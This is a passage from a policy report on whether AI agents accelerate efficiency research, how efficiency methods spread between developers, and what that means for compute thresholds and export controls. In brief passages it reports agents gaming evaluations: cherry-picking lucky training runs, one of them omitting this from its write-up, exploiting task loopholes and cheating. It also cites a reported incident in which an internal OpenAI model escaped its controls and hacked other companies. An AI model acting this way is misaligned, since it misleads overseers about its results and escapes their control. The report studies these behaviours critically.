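Human researchers found most of the improvements behind these rates. It is hard to tell how much AI systems now add, because reports of AI-run research often group together four achievements: writing code for a researcher, speeding up existing training code, rediscovering a known method, and finding a new method that lowers the compute a frontier model needs. A new method directly changes what a training compute threshold can stop, whereas faster code only lets the same chips do more work. Help with coding affects efficiency only if it leads researchers to better methods or faster programs.

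### Writing code and running experiments

According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, the company's coding agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI cautions that part of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate, as Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan* (2026) reports.

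Success also depended on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. That code directly affects how much computing the models need, so the average success rate may overstate how well agents handle efficiency engineering.

A completed task may be as minor as watching a training run for errors. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) notes that more research activity does not by itself mean faster scientific progress. OpenAI measures results with an in-house version of Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks. The Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports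 that OpenAI's frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year by this measure since August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. That is about 17% faster, but the two figures cover different periods and use different versions of the index. A developer can also raise its score by training with more compute, so even a clear acceleration would not show how much came from better algorithms.

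OpenAI asked 101 research staff how much of their team's compute they would give up to keep the agents for three months, and the median answer was 30%. Someone who would give up 30% but no more thinks a team with agents and 70 chips is about as productive as a team with 100 chips and no agents. These answers are opinions about a hypothetical choice, and they concern the compute needed to do research. The compute needed to train a given model could stay the same even if agents make researchers more productive.

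### Speeding up existing training code

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, is a well-known early case of an AI system speeding up the training of AI models. Gemini models proposed changes to a program, an automatic test scored each version, and the system built on the versions that scored well. One of the programs was a kernel (a short routine that runs on the chip) that multiplied matrices during Gemini's training. AlphaEvolve made the kernel 23% faster, and Google DeepMind said this cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. The kernel had evidently taken only about 5% of that time, so even a perfect version could not have saved much more than that.

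A 1% saving is worth real money to Google. At a threefold annual rate of progress, it is worth about three days.

Anthropic has reported much larger speed-ups on a small test, in which it asks its models to maximise the speed of code that trains a small language model on an ordinary processor. Claude Opus 4 sped up the code about threefold in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview sped it up about 52-fold in April 2026. Because the task is fixed, the results are good evidence that the models have improved at this kind of optimisation, although later models may also have trained on more examples of similar work.

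The possible speed-up depends on how wasteful the original code is. Removing the waste makes a program 50 times faster if it wastes 98% of its running time, but only 1.11 times faster if it wastes 10%. Engineers at large AI companies have already spent years tuning their training code, so an agent has much less waste to remove. The result therefore does not mean that AI could make frontier training 52 times cheaper.

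AI agents find it harder to speed up code that is already well tuned. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* describes a test in which agents tried to shorten the training of an image classifier on a single A100 chip while keeping its accuracy at 94%. The best existing program took 1.98 seconds. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not improve on it, so the testers gave them an older program that took 2.59 seconds. Claude Fable 5 set a record, but it was the most prone of the three to exploit loopholes in the task.

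METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has tried to compare what such gains cost when people produce them with what they cost when AI agents do. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed error as quickly as possible on eight H100s. Since 2024, contestants have cut the time from 45 minutes to under three through algorithmic changes and faster code. METR estimates that each further 1% improvement now costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour.

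METR then estimated the agents' "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people become more cost-effective than AI. After preliminary agent runs costing more than $10,000, it put the horizon between $0 and $3,000. Even at the top of that range, agents can compete with people only for about the first 1% of improvement. The estimate is rough and dates from July 2026, but unlike a speed-up figure alone, it indicates whether agents add anything that a company couldn't get from its engineers for less.

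METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) found no clear acceleration in progress on seven long-running optimisation problems, including the NanoGPT and CIFAR-10 contests, the chess engine Stockfish and a text-compression prize. This is evidence that agents are not speeding up such work generally, but the records are mostly public and would not include an improvement that a company kept to itself.

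### Rediscovering a published method

Epoch AI's InnovationEval tests whether an AI system can match a recent human discovery that it has never seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports the first results. The discovery to match was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a post-training method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 were each given 3,000 GPU-hours and a strong existing method to improve on, but no internet access. Each agent had to come up with ideas, write the code, run the experiments and decide what to try next.

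The main measure was the share of SDPO's improvement that the agent recovered:

share recovered = (agent's score − baseline score) / (SDPO score − baseline score)

On a generous reading, Sol recovered 35% of SDPO's improvement over the baseline. If the baseline scored 50 and SDPO scored 60, for example, Sol would have scored 53.5. But Sol's method made training significantly slower, and part of its score came from repeated runs that the task did not allow. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar training times and counted only the permitted part of the method, the share fell to 15%. The adjustment for time matters because a method that scores higher by using more compute is not an efficiency gain. Sol also seems to have reached its result by copying earlier methods it could see.

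Fable 5 claimed an improvement, but Owen and Bye rejected it. The agent had repeated almost identical training runs and kept the ones that happened to score well, which it described in its own working as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Sol did the same and left it out of its write-up. Selecting runs this way can show an improvement where there is none. If the scores of identical runs vary randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the best of 20 runs will on average be almost two points above the typical run. Someone using agents for efficiency research would therefore have to repeat the winning experiment before believing its result.

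Access to the SDPO method helped, but not enough for any of the models to match the original paper. GPT-6 Astra, a later model whose training data probably included the paper, got the highest score by partly reconstructing the method from memory. Fable 5.1 also tried to implement SDPO but stopped after several failed experiments. Fable 5 fell short even when Owen and Bye gave it the paper's text. They conclude that having ideas and carrying them out are both still bottlenecks.

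This first version covers a single post-training method, so it doesn't show how often agents would succeed across many problems. It also compares the agents with a human project that worked well enough to publish, and a fairer comparison would include some of the many human projects that end without a useful method. Owen and Bye stress that recent models score far better on the task than models from a year ago would have.

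### Looking for new methods

Agents may recover so little partly because they mostly adjust settings instead of changing the method. In *AI4AI-Bench* (2026), agents are given ten existing training projects and have to improve the learning algorithm in each. The original algorithm scores 0.1 on a scale that runs to 1, and every system tested averaged below 0.2. More than half of the submissions left the learning procedure unchanged. Those that changed it averaged 0.226, compared with 0.126 for the rest.

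That difference is more than four times its standard error, but it doesn't prove that changing the algorithm caused the higher scores. Agents may have been more willing to change the algorithm on tasks where an improvement was easy to find. Leaving out the task with the largest gains narrows the gap, with scores of 0.182 against 0.128. Asking a model for more reasoning effort did not reliably raise scores.

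Agents do worse still when they have no score to improve. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, July 2026) reports two "shadow evaluations", led from Princeton University. In each, an agent had six days to answer the central question of an unpublished paper submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, with web access, computing credits and a $3,000 budget for using AI models. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results.

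The human reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them two and one out of six, according to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra gave similar results. The agents had set up the machines, run hundreds of experiments and written the papers without help, but they struggled to decide what to pursue. They gave up their most ambitious aims within a day, often because of tests on poor or artificial data, and never fundamentally changed course. In their own reviews, the agents identified many of the problems that the human reviewers later found, but they responded by adding caveats. Neither agent spent half of its budget, and one stopped seven hours early.

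Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. The study's leaders also acknowledge, in the AI as Normal Technology essay *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, that they are known for doubting claims of explosive AI progress. Partly for that reason, they recruited collaborators who disagreed with them.

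The failures matter less for efficiency than they might seem to. Kirgis and colleagues expect rapid progress in making AI systems faster and more efficient, because researchers can check whether a change works. An agent needs little judgement about what makes a good research question to measure how much compute a new optimiser saves, but it still has to decide which small gains deserve a larger and more expensive test.

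An AI agent has already found a new method that saves compute when a model is used. In AutoTTS, a team from several American universities, Google and Meta asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to write rules for how a model should divide its effort when it answers a hard question. The rules determine when the model starts another attempt, continues one or abandons it. The team had stored many attempts in advance, so the agent could test thousands of rules without running the model again. The search took 160 minutes and cost $39.90.

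The Decoder's *Researchers let Claude Code discover AI scaling algorithms* reports that, on mathematics problems, the resulting rule used about 70% fewer tokens than a common method that generates 64 answers and takes a majority vote, with no loss of accuracy. Majority voting is a wasteful baseline, and people had already written several rules that improve on it. The agent's rule beat those too, presumably by a smaller margin. The rule does not change the model's training FLOP.

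The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every one workday* quotes OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.6 Sol helped cut the cost of serving its models by 20%. The claim doesn't include the model's share of the work. Such savings can affect AI development, because training by trial and error requires a model to generate huge numbers of answers. Cheaper generation also allows more copies of an AI researcher to run on the same chips.

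OpenAI's account of its own models comes closest to showing the remaining achievement, a new method, found by AI, that lowers the compute a frontier model needs. According to Infobae, the people who worked on pretraining GPT-6 Astra credited humans with all of its central ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One researcher credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. For both models, post-training researchers credited people with every idea they named.

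Pretraining uses a large share of a model's training compute, so an AI contribution there could matter a lot. But these are a few people's recollections, and they don't show how much compute, if any, the ideas saved. A method can also do well in tests and then disappoint in a real system, as one of the weak-to-strong methods did on Claude Sonnet 4.

### How much compute a discovery needs

AI can supply many more ideas than a human team, but somebody still has to test them. The compute needed for testing affects both how fast a large company can improve its methods and what a group with a few hidden chips could find.

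Barnett's study of 36 innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 is the main evidence on this. For each one, he added up the operations in the paper that introduced it and recorded the speed of the hardware the researchers used. The table below shows some examples. The times assume the H100 speed used earlier, and the last column converts the speed of the researchers' hardware into an equivalent number of H100s at Barnett's rate.

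| Innovation | What it does | Operations (FLOP) | Time on one H100 | Hardware used, in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | Splits text into tokens | 9 × 10¹⁸ | 6 hours | 0.02 |
| Transformer | Relates tokens through attention | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 28 hours | 0.09 |
| RMSNorm | Keeps a network's internal values stable | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 4 days | 0.15 |
| FlashAttention | Moves less data during attention | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 18 days | 2.5 |
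| ZeRO | Spreads a model's memory across many chips | Negligible | Negligible | 50 |

A government could cap how many operations a researcher performs in a month or how much hardware a researcher owns. The two caps would stop different discoveries. ZeRO needed almost no operations, but its inventors had to test it on many chips at once. The transformer needed only one machine with eight old chips. Barnett found that capping operations at the compute used to train GPT-2 would have ruled out only about half of the innovations, a similar share to the eight-H100 hardware cap. He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

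Nine of the 36 innovations took negligible computation to test. Many such innovations perform the same calculation faster, so a researcher can confirm that the answers match after a few steps, without training a whole model. Agents are already good at this work because the test is quick and clear. A limit on experimental compute would therefore do least to stop the efficiency research that AI does best, although much of that research only makes code faster.

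Other discoveries are getting more expensive. Among innovations that used a significant amount of compute, the number of operations grew about 2.5-fold a year and the speed of the hardware about 2.1-fold. The compute that a dollar buys grew only 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were spending more. If the trend continues to 2028, the median innovation of this kind will take about 10²⁴ FLOP, more than 200 times the 4 × 10²¹ FLOP that an InnovationEval agent would have had if its GPUs were H100s.

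The trend may overstate how much compute discoveries require, because researchers with few chips can find ways to use less, and Barnett thinks a shortage might also push them towards methods that suit small systems. But his figures leave out the compute other teams later use to confirm that a method still helps in larger models. Scher expects a researcher working in secret to struggle with that step.

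Running an AI researcher also takes compute. By October, the median OpenAI researcher was using agents that would cost an outside customer about $2,400 a day, and the top tenth were using at least $23,000 worth a day. A company with a large data centre can run such agents alongside its experiments, but a hidden group with a hundred chips would have to divide them between the agents and the experiments.

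Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI sees compute as a possible constraint on its experiments, one that could become more important as agents remove other constraints. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI had made more compute available at the same time, so the increase can't be attributed entirely to agents.

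### Does AI research speed itself up?

An efficiency discovery can help produce the next one. If better methods yield a more capable AI, and that AI does better research, progress might feed on itself. Suppose each improvement leads to a further improvement r times as large. The total, including the original, is then

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1 / (1 − r)

as long as r is less than one. If r is 0.5, the loop doubles the effect of the first improvement and then fades. If r is one or more, the sum has no limit and progress sustains itself until something else stops it.

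Ramez Naam, a technology writer, estimates that the real loop would have to be about five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. In the simple model above, that puts r between 0.1 and 0.2, so the loop would currently add 11% to 25% to the effect of an improvement.

Naam is sceptical partly because large increases in AI use have led to much smaller increases in results. In OpenAI's data, researchers' token use per person rose 124-fold. Engineers produced about seven times as much code, but researchers ran only 1.6 times as many experiments as the 2025 average. Anthropic's figures show a similar gap. Its technical staff estimated that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI, but the company thought that doubling its overall rate of progress through such productivity gains would take roughly ten times that uplift.

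If people can automate only part of a process, the rest soon limits the whole. Speeding up a fraction p of the work by a factor s speeds up the total by

1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

If agents did half of the work a hundred times faster, research as a whole would go only about twice as fast; if they did 90% of it, research would go about nine times as fast. So the effect could stay modest for some time and then grow quickly as agents take over the last human tasks, unless a shortage of compute holds it back.

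Naam's estimate could go out of date because the experiment count covers a period when many OpenAI researchers had only just begun to use agents heavily. Agents did about half a working day of work per researcher each day in May and 5.7 working days in October. Token use began from a low level, which makes it a poor starting point for measuring diminishing returns. Experiments in 2026 may also be better designed than those in 2025, which a count doesn't capture. Naam acknowledges that the figures don't come from a controlled experiment and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

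Naam has since found more support for his view in OpenAI's later data. He writes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the length of research task OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than prominent forecasts implied. In July that length was about 15 minutes. Naam also mentions strong claims by the Chinese company Alibaba about AI that improves itself, but he doesn't count them as clear evidence of autonomous self-improvement.

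In small experiments, AI agents have improved themselves for a while. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let an agent rewrite its own program and keep the versions that did best on hidden tests of AI research. The agent found seven successive improvements in eight days, and they carried over to tasks outside the loop. Its cheating rate on a separate group of tasks also fell from 55% to 32%. Srikanth and colleagues work for Weco AI, which develops such agents. Their system improved how the agent searches for ideas and manages its memory but could not retrain the underlying language model, so the experiment covers only part of the self-improvement loop.

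Repeatedly retraining a model has proved less reliable. In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), agents post-trained small language models over multiple rounds in five subjects, guided by practice tests. In 24 of 45 cases, the final model did worse than the model from the round with the best practice result. The largest gain, from 24% to 38% in medicine, came partly from teaching the model to end its answer with the letter of an option. An agent that keeps retraining a model can lose earlier gains or improve something other than the intended ability.

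The loop doesn't have to sustain itself to matter for compute-based governance, though. If AI only doubled the pace of efficiency research, required compute would fall ninefold a year instead of threefold. Even that speedup, which is far short of an intelligence explosion, would let dangerous training fit on a cluster a hundredth of the size in about two years instead of four.

### What would show a large gain

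Outside tests indicate that agents can do much of the engineering in AI research, can improve code when they have a clear score to improve, and have invented at least one useful rule for running models with less compute. No agent in these tests found a new method that greatly lowers the compute needed to train a frontier model. Claims about faster research inside OpenAI, Anthropic and Google rest on the companies' own measurements, and outsiders cannot check how the companies chose the tasks or judged success.

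A company may have made a large discovery of this kind and kept it secret. *When AI Builds AI*, a report by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that evidence on the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information". The lack of a public example is therefore better evidence about models outsiders can test than about companies' latest internal systems.

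A convincing demonstration would start from the best known training recipe, because a large gain over a weak one may only rediscover known improvements. The agent would propose a change, and independent researchers would train models with and without it at several sizes, perhaps from 10²⁰ to 10²³ FLOP. They would run each version more than once and measure how much compute it needed to reach the same ability. If the new recipe needed half as much at every size, the agent's efficiency gain would be twofold, equal to about seven and a half months of progress at the rate of threefold a year. If the saving grew with size, the discovery would matter more to large developers than a single small test suggested.

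The researchers would also have to check where the idea came from. GPT-6 Astra's result on InnovationEval shows how easily a remembered method can look new, so they would need to keep a record of the agent's work and search earlier papers. They should also report the cost of finding the method, including failed experiments and running the agent. A high cost wouldn't make the method less dangerous once it existed, but it would show who else could have found it.

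OpenRSI, an open research group whose partners include the University of Washington and UC Berkeley, is preparing a project that could provide part of this evidence. The group plans to score agents against the human recipe they start from. One sample task covers pretraining at several model sizes, from 550 million to about 2.5 billion parameters, with 18,432 H100-hours for each run. At the speed assumed earlier, each run would use nearly 3 × 10²² FLOP, about a four-hundredth of the European threshold. An AI-made gain that held across those sizes would be the strongest public sign so far that agents can lower the compute needed for training. However, only a frontier developer could confirm that the gain still held in a run hundreds of times larger.

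## How a discovery reaches other developers

An efficiency gain that one company keeps to itself makes only that company's training cheaper. A group that inspectors cannot see benefits only if it learns the method or finds it independently. A useful method is easier to pass on than chips or model weights because it can fit in a few sentences. For example, DeepMind's corrected rule for dividing compute between model size and data is to use about 20 tokens of text for each parameter, a ratio that anyone who has heard it can use.

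A developer who hears of a method still has to find out whether it works, since many promising ideas fail in larger models, and then has to train something with it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) takes three months as an example of how long a new training run might last, and the leading companies keep improving in the meantime. The delay before a rival benefits is therefore roughly

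delay = time until the idea gets out + time to make it work + time to train a model

### The routes

Publication gives everyone the method at once. Google researchers published the transformer in June 2017, and OpenAI released its first GPT model, built on that design, a year later. OpenAI needed the year to find a use for the design and make it work, so the delay was not due to secrecy. The leading companies now publish much less. The Institute for Progress (IFP) notes that OpenAI still described its GPT-3 training recipe in detail in 2020 and Google published detailed scaling laws in 2022.

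A company that releases a model's weights with a technical report gives readers a working example as well as a description. Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 in July 2025, and its technical report describes an architecture similar to that of DeepSeek-V3, released about six and a half months earlier. The report is at least as important as the weights, because the weights alone would have shown the layout of the network but not the optimiser or the choice of training data.

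People who change employers can pass on unpublished methods. Epoch AI cites moves from OpenAI to the French company Mistral AI, and adds that researchers at different companies also gossip. There is no good estimate of how long methods take to spread this way, but a new hire could explain an idea on their first day. New hires may also know which ideas failed. Papers rarely report failures, and knowing about them could save the new employer many experiments. However, the companies with the most compute also attract the most people. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

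Theft is harder to document, because a company that has stolen a method has good reason to hide it and the victim may never find out. IFP expects research advances to become more valuable to intelligence services and rival companies as AI takes over more of the research. It also expects some AI agents to seek these advances, to improve their own capabilities or to complete tasks they otherwise couldn't. A thief who took working code as well as the idea would save much of the time needed to implement the idea.

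Rivals can also reconstruct a method from a few public clues. Within seven months of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's protein model, a small academic team produced a similar model called RoseTTAFold. The team knew the general outline of DeepMind's design but not the exact architecture or training techniques, which DeepMind published on the day RoseTTAFold appeared. Epoch AI puts RoseTTAFold's average accuracy at about 80% in a standard competition, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2. RoseTTAFold probably also used about half as much compute, which may explain part of the difference.

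Other developers were even quicker to imitate OpenAI's o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* counts four months from OpenAI's release of a preview in September 2024 to DeepSeek-R1, the first really capable open reasoning model. It also relays a second-hand report that Anthropic reproduced the approach within two weeks of the announcement, though OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time earlier, which would make the true delay longer. Open developers took more than a year to match GPT-4, possibly because that required a very large training run, while matching o1 depended more on knowing what to try. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and its speculative figure for o1 is ten times higher.

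Rivals may move this fast partly because they learn from the announcement that the effort will succeed. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners managed soon after the first one did. A company that keeps its method secret can therefore still help its competitors by announcing the result.

Epoch AI doubts that copying methods can make up for having a tenth of the compute, since large companies copy small ones too. It also points out that MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese companies, spend much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, which they probably wouldn't do if they could copy everything they needed. This is a good argument about who will lead the field, but it is less relevant to the access effect, because a group that only wants an older capability doesn't have to catch up with the leaders.

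### Distillation

Distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, passes on a capability without the method behind it. Someone who trains a model on a million of Claude's answers learns nothing about which optimiser Anthropic used. But a secret efficiency gain can still help rivals indirectly if a company uses it to train a stronger model and sells access, because other developers can then copy some of that model's ability from its answers.

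Chinese developers appear to distill American models on a large scale. According to 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice and covers AI risk, Anthropic says that Alibaba alone exchanged more than 151 million messages with Claude in three months. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that in September three US security agencies accused Chinese developers of "malicious" distillation of American models. International Business Times' *China Turns To American AI To Train Its Own Models* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 300 papers, patents and other Chinese documents. Reuters found that the practice had spread from academic research to commercial development, and that companies were writing software to automate it.

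It doesn't take much data. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, or roughly four billion tokens, to distil R1 into smaller models based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Epoch AI lists how they scored on a mathematics test and on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions:

| Model | Active parameters | Mathematics (MATH) | Science (GPQA Diamond) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (the original) | 37 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% |
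| Distilled, large | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, medium | 7 billion | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, small | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The seven-billion-parameter model kept nearly all of R1's mathematical ability but lost much of its ability in science. Distillation cut the pretraining compute needed for a given mathematics score by several orders of magnitude, but only several-fold for a given science score. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that it cuts the compute needed for broad ability several-fold, but less than tenfold. A dangerous skill may be narrow, and the saving could then be much larger.

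A leading company can limit distillation by keeping its strongest model private or choosing its customers, but neither step limits the spread of a method that has already leaked. Developers who distil still need to train by trial and error if they want a model that reasons well on many kinds of task.

### Measured lags

Several organisations have measured how far some developers are behind others. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open model available and looked for the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares models' hacking skills on 70 short tasks and on simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a complete attack. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists later results on hacking and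 on a visual test about assembling IKEA furniture.

Other estimates compare countries. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports on tests that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran on DeepSeek V4 Pro.

| Source | Models compared | What the tests covered | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Open and closed, January to May 2026 | General capability index | 4 months |
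| AISI | Open and closed, up to June 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed, September 2026 | Furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| CAISI, in The Decoder | DeepSeek V4 Pro and US models | Five fields, including hacking and mathematics | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | Chinese and US, since 2023 | General capability index | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
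| 80,000 Hours | Chinese and US, late 2026 | Dozens of tests | 6.5 months |

The four-month figure depends on a lenient definition of catching up. An open model counts as having caught up with an older one if it scores higher in at least 5% of statistical resamples. When Epoch AI required the open model's central score to be higher, the lag rose to six months.

AISI's result is a range because it ran two kinds of test. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, matched closed models from four months earlier. On a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI had measured lags of six to ten months through most of 2025, so open models seem to have been catching up in this field. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities.

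Chinese developers may now be falling further behind. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) wrote in late November that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave their models as much as nine months behind. CAISI had already described a widening gap in its report on DeepSeek, but The Decoder notes that an independent index showed the gap staying roughly constant.

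All the lags based on public benchmarks may be too short, because leading companies don't release every model they have and open models tend to do worse on tests their developers haven't seen. *How far behind are open models* finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Benchmark scores may also be a poor guide to practical use. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, claim that nobody used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work, and date the real breakthrough for open models to the summer of 2026.

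### What a capability lag says about methods

A lag in capability is only indirect evidence of how quickly methods spread, partly because it also depends on how many chips a developer has. At the threefold annual rate used earlier, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would be about two years behind even if it learnt each new method on the day of its discovery. A developer can also get within a few months of the leader by distilling the leader's model, without knowing how the leader trained it.

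The American lead over China shows how these causes mix. 80,000 Hours puts the US advantage in computing power at roughly 16-fold. Researchers estimate that this alone would leave Chinese models 13 months behind, twice the lag measured in tests. According to 80,000 Hours, the Institute for Progress estimates that distillation closes about half of the gap, equivalent to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. These figures are consistent, because a fourfold increase closes half of a 16-fold gap on a logarithmic scale (16 = 4 × 4).

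An estimate based only on computing power effectively assumes that both countries have equally good methods. The lag could still be six and a half months if Chinese methods were worse and distillation helped more than estimated, or if Chinese researchers had invented better methods and distillation helped less.

If American companies slowed down, the effect on Chinese companies would depend partly on where their progress comes from. In their December essay *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate China's own chips, talent and data from what it gets from the United States, including smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and returning researchers. A Chinese company that relied on distillation would have less to copy if American progress slowed, while one that already had the methods could keep using them.

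As scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, most published lags also measure how long ago the leader had the follower's present ability, not how long the follower will take to reach the leader's. Catching up could take much longer than the published lag if the leader has just found a large efficiency gain and kept it secret.

To measure directly how methods spread, researchers would have to record when each company first used a method and where the company learnt about it. Outsiders can do this for published methods and open models, but seldom for secret ones.

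### Does AI-run research change the pace?

AI-run research could make discoveries spread faster by storing them in more places. A human team might keep an idea among five people, but a company that uses agents may have it in thousands of working files and logs, any of which could leak. An agent that got past its controls could also carry research out of the company. IFP cites an incident in which an OpenAI model, in use only inside the company, got past its controls, reached the open internet and hacked into other companies' systems.

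Published methods also get into the training data of later models. GPT-6 Astra partly reconstructed one from memory in the InnovationEval test. A developer who had never read the paper could learn the method by asking such a model for help.

Rivals' agents might also find the same thing. Suppose n rivals search independently and each finds a method at an average rate of λ times a year. The expected wait until the first of them finds it is then

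1 / (nλ)

If five rivals each find the method at a rate of 0.2 per year, the average wait until the first one finds it is a year. If agents triple each rival's rate, the wait falls to four months. These figures assume independent searches, but the searches wouldn't be independent, because many companies use similar models trained on the same papers. Their agents might all suggest the method in the same month, or all miss it.

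InnovationEval showed that agents are not yet good at this kind of rediscovery. Even an agent that had the original paper did not match the paper's result, so a leaked description doesn't guarantee a working copy.

Other effects would slow the spread. If agents do most of the work, fewer people will understand the result well enough to explain it to a friend or take it to a new job. The discovery may also be too complicated to explain in a few sentences, for example if it consists of seventy independent changes that each cut compute by 1% and together halve it. A thief would need the code itself, and some of the changes might not help in another company's system. Like Pilz and colleagues, Epoch AI thinks AI-run research could widen the largest companies' lead.

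Simple, general methods will probably spread at least as fast as before, because AI agents can search for them and help implement them, while a long list of small improvements will probably stay longer with the company that made it. No measurements yet show which kind of discovery AI systems will mostly make, though the speed-ups they have produced so far look more like small improvements.

### The dispute over publishing research

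Some alignment researchers think that people who care about safety should keep almost all of their insights about AI private. Far more people and money go into capability than into alignment, so publishing a result may help capability more, even if its author meant it for alignment. On this view, anyone deciding whether to publish should ask which of the two the result helps more, and shouldn't dismiss the question because the effect is probably small.

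Others reply that secrecy would do more harm, because researchers need criticism to think well and learn a lot from studying how capability researchers work. Publishing an idea also usually has little effect, since the field already has too many ideas and ignores those without strong evidence. The valuable knowledge is which ideas are right. This reply is weakest for efficiency gains. A faster training method that has been tested comes with the evidence that would make others adopt it, and even some opponents of general secrecy would hesitate to publish one.

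IFP wants companies to publish more about their scaling laws, how much better algorithms, data and distillation contribute to their progress, and how much research their AI systems do. Outsiders could then forecast progress and plan for it, and alignment researchers would have more information to work with. IFP believes that most leading companies in the United States and China already understand the general science, so publishing it would barely change the balance between them. It makes an exception for some cutting-edge breakthroughs, especially those that foreign companies don't know about. It also doesn't want the law to force companies to publish this kind of information.

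States could also share alignment methods and keep capability methods to themselves, as *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment* proposes. The essay argues that a better way to detect deception, for instance, makes every country safer without helping any of them train a larger model. For methods that improve both alignment and capability, it suggests removing the details that help capability or, where that is impossible, accepting the loss of a small capability advantage.

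These positions differ on how to treat an efficiency gain found during alignment work. The hypothetical laboratory whose AI system finds an optimiser that needs a fifth of the compute might use it to learn how to make models less deceptive. Under the strictest rule, the laboratory would share neither the optimiser nor the method for reducing deception outside a trusted group. This would slow the spread of the optimiser, but it would also keep the method from developers outside the group.

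Under IFP's proposal, the laboratory would report how much its algorithms had improved, but could keep the details secret if foreign companies lacked them. Even the reported figure might help rivals, since a fivefold saving would reveal that a better optimiser exists. The secrecy exception also protects American leadership rather than compute control. If every large Chinese company already knew the optimiser, IFP's argument would favour publishing it, even though a group with a hundred chips might still learn from the publication.

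Sharing only the alignment part would work well here because the two results are separable. The laboratory could publish the treatment with code that uses an ordinary optimiser, and others could check it using five times the compute. If the original experiment took 10²¹ FLOP, or about 700 chip-hours at the speed assumed earlier, they would need about 3,500 chip-hours. A well-funded group could pay for that, but a university might not be able to repeat many such experiments.

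An alignment method can't be separated from a compute saving when the method is what produces the saving. Training that makes a model more honest might also let it learn from fewer examples, and then no edit could remove that gain and leave the method usable. The essay would accept a small capability gain in that case, but it sets no limit on what counts as small. It proposes an independent authority to judge what counts as an alignment improvement. Such an authority could also test a method privately before anyone decided whether to publish it, although its staff would then also know how the method worked.

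## What thresholds, export controls and verification lose

Once a more efficient method spreads, it weakens each compute instrument differently. Thresholds stop covering some of the models they were meant to cover. Export controls still leave their target with fewer chips, but the target can do more with each one. Inspectors verifying a ban on large training runs have to look for smaller clusters. The rates at which required compute falls can be used to estimate how long each instrument will remain effective and how much a single discovery shortens that time.

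### The thresholds now in force

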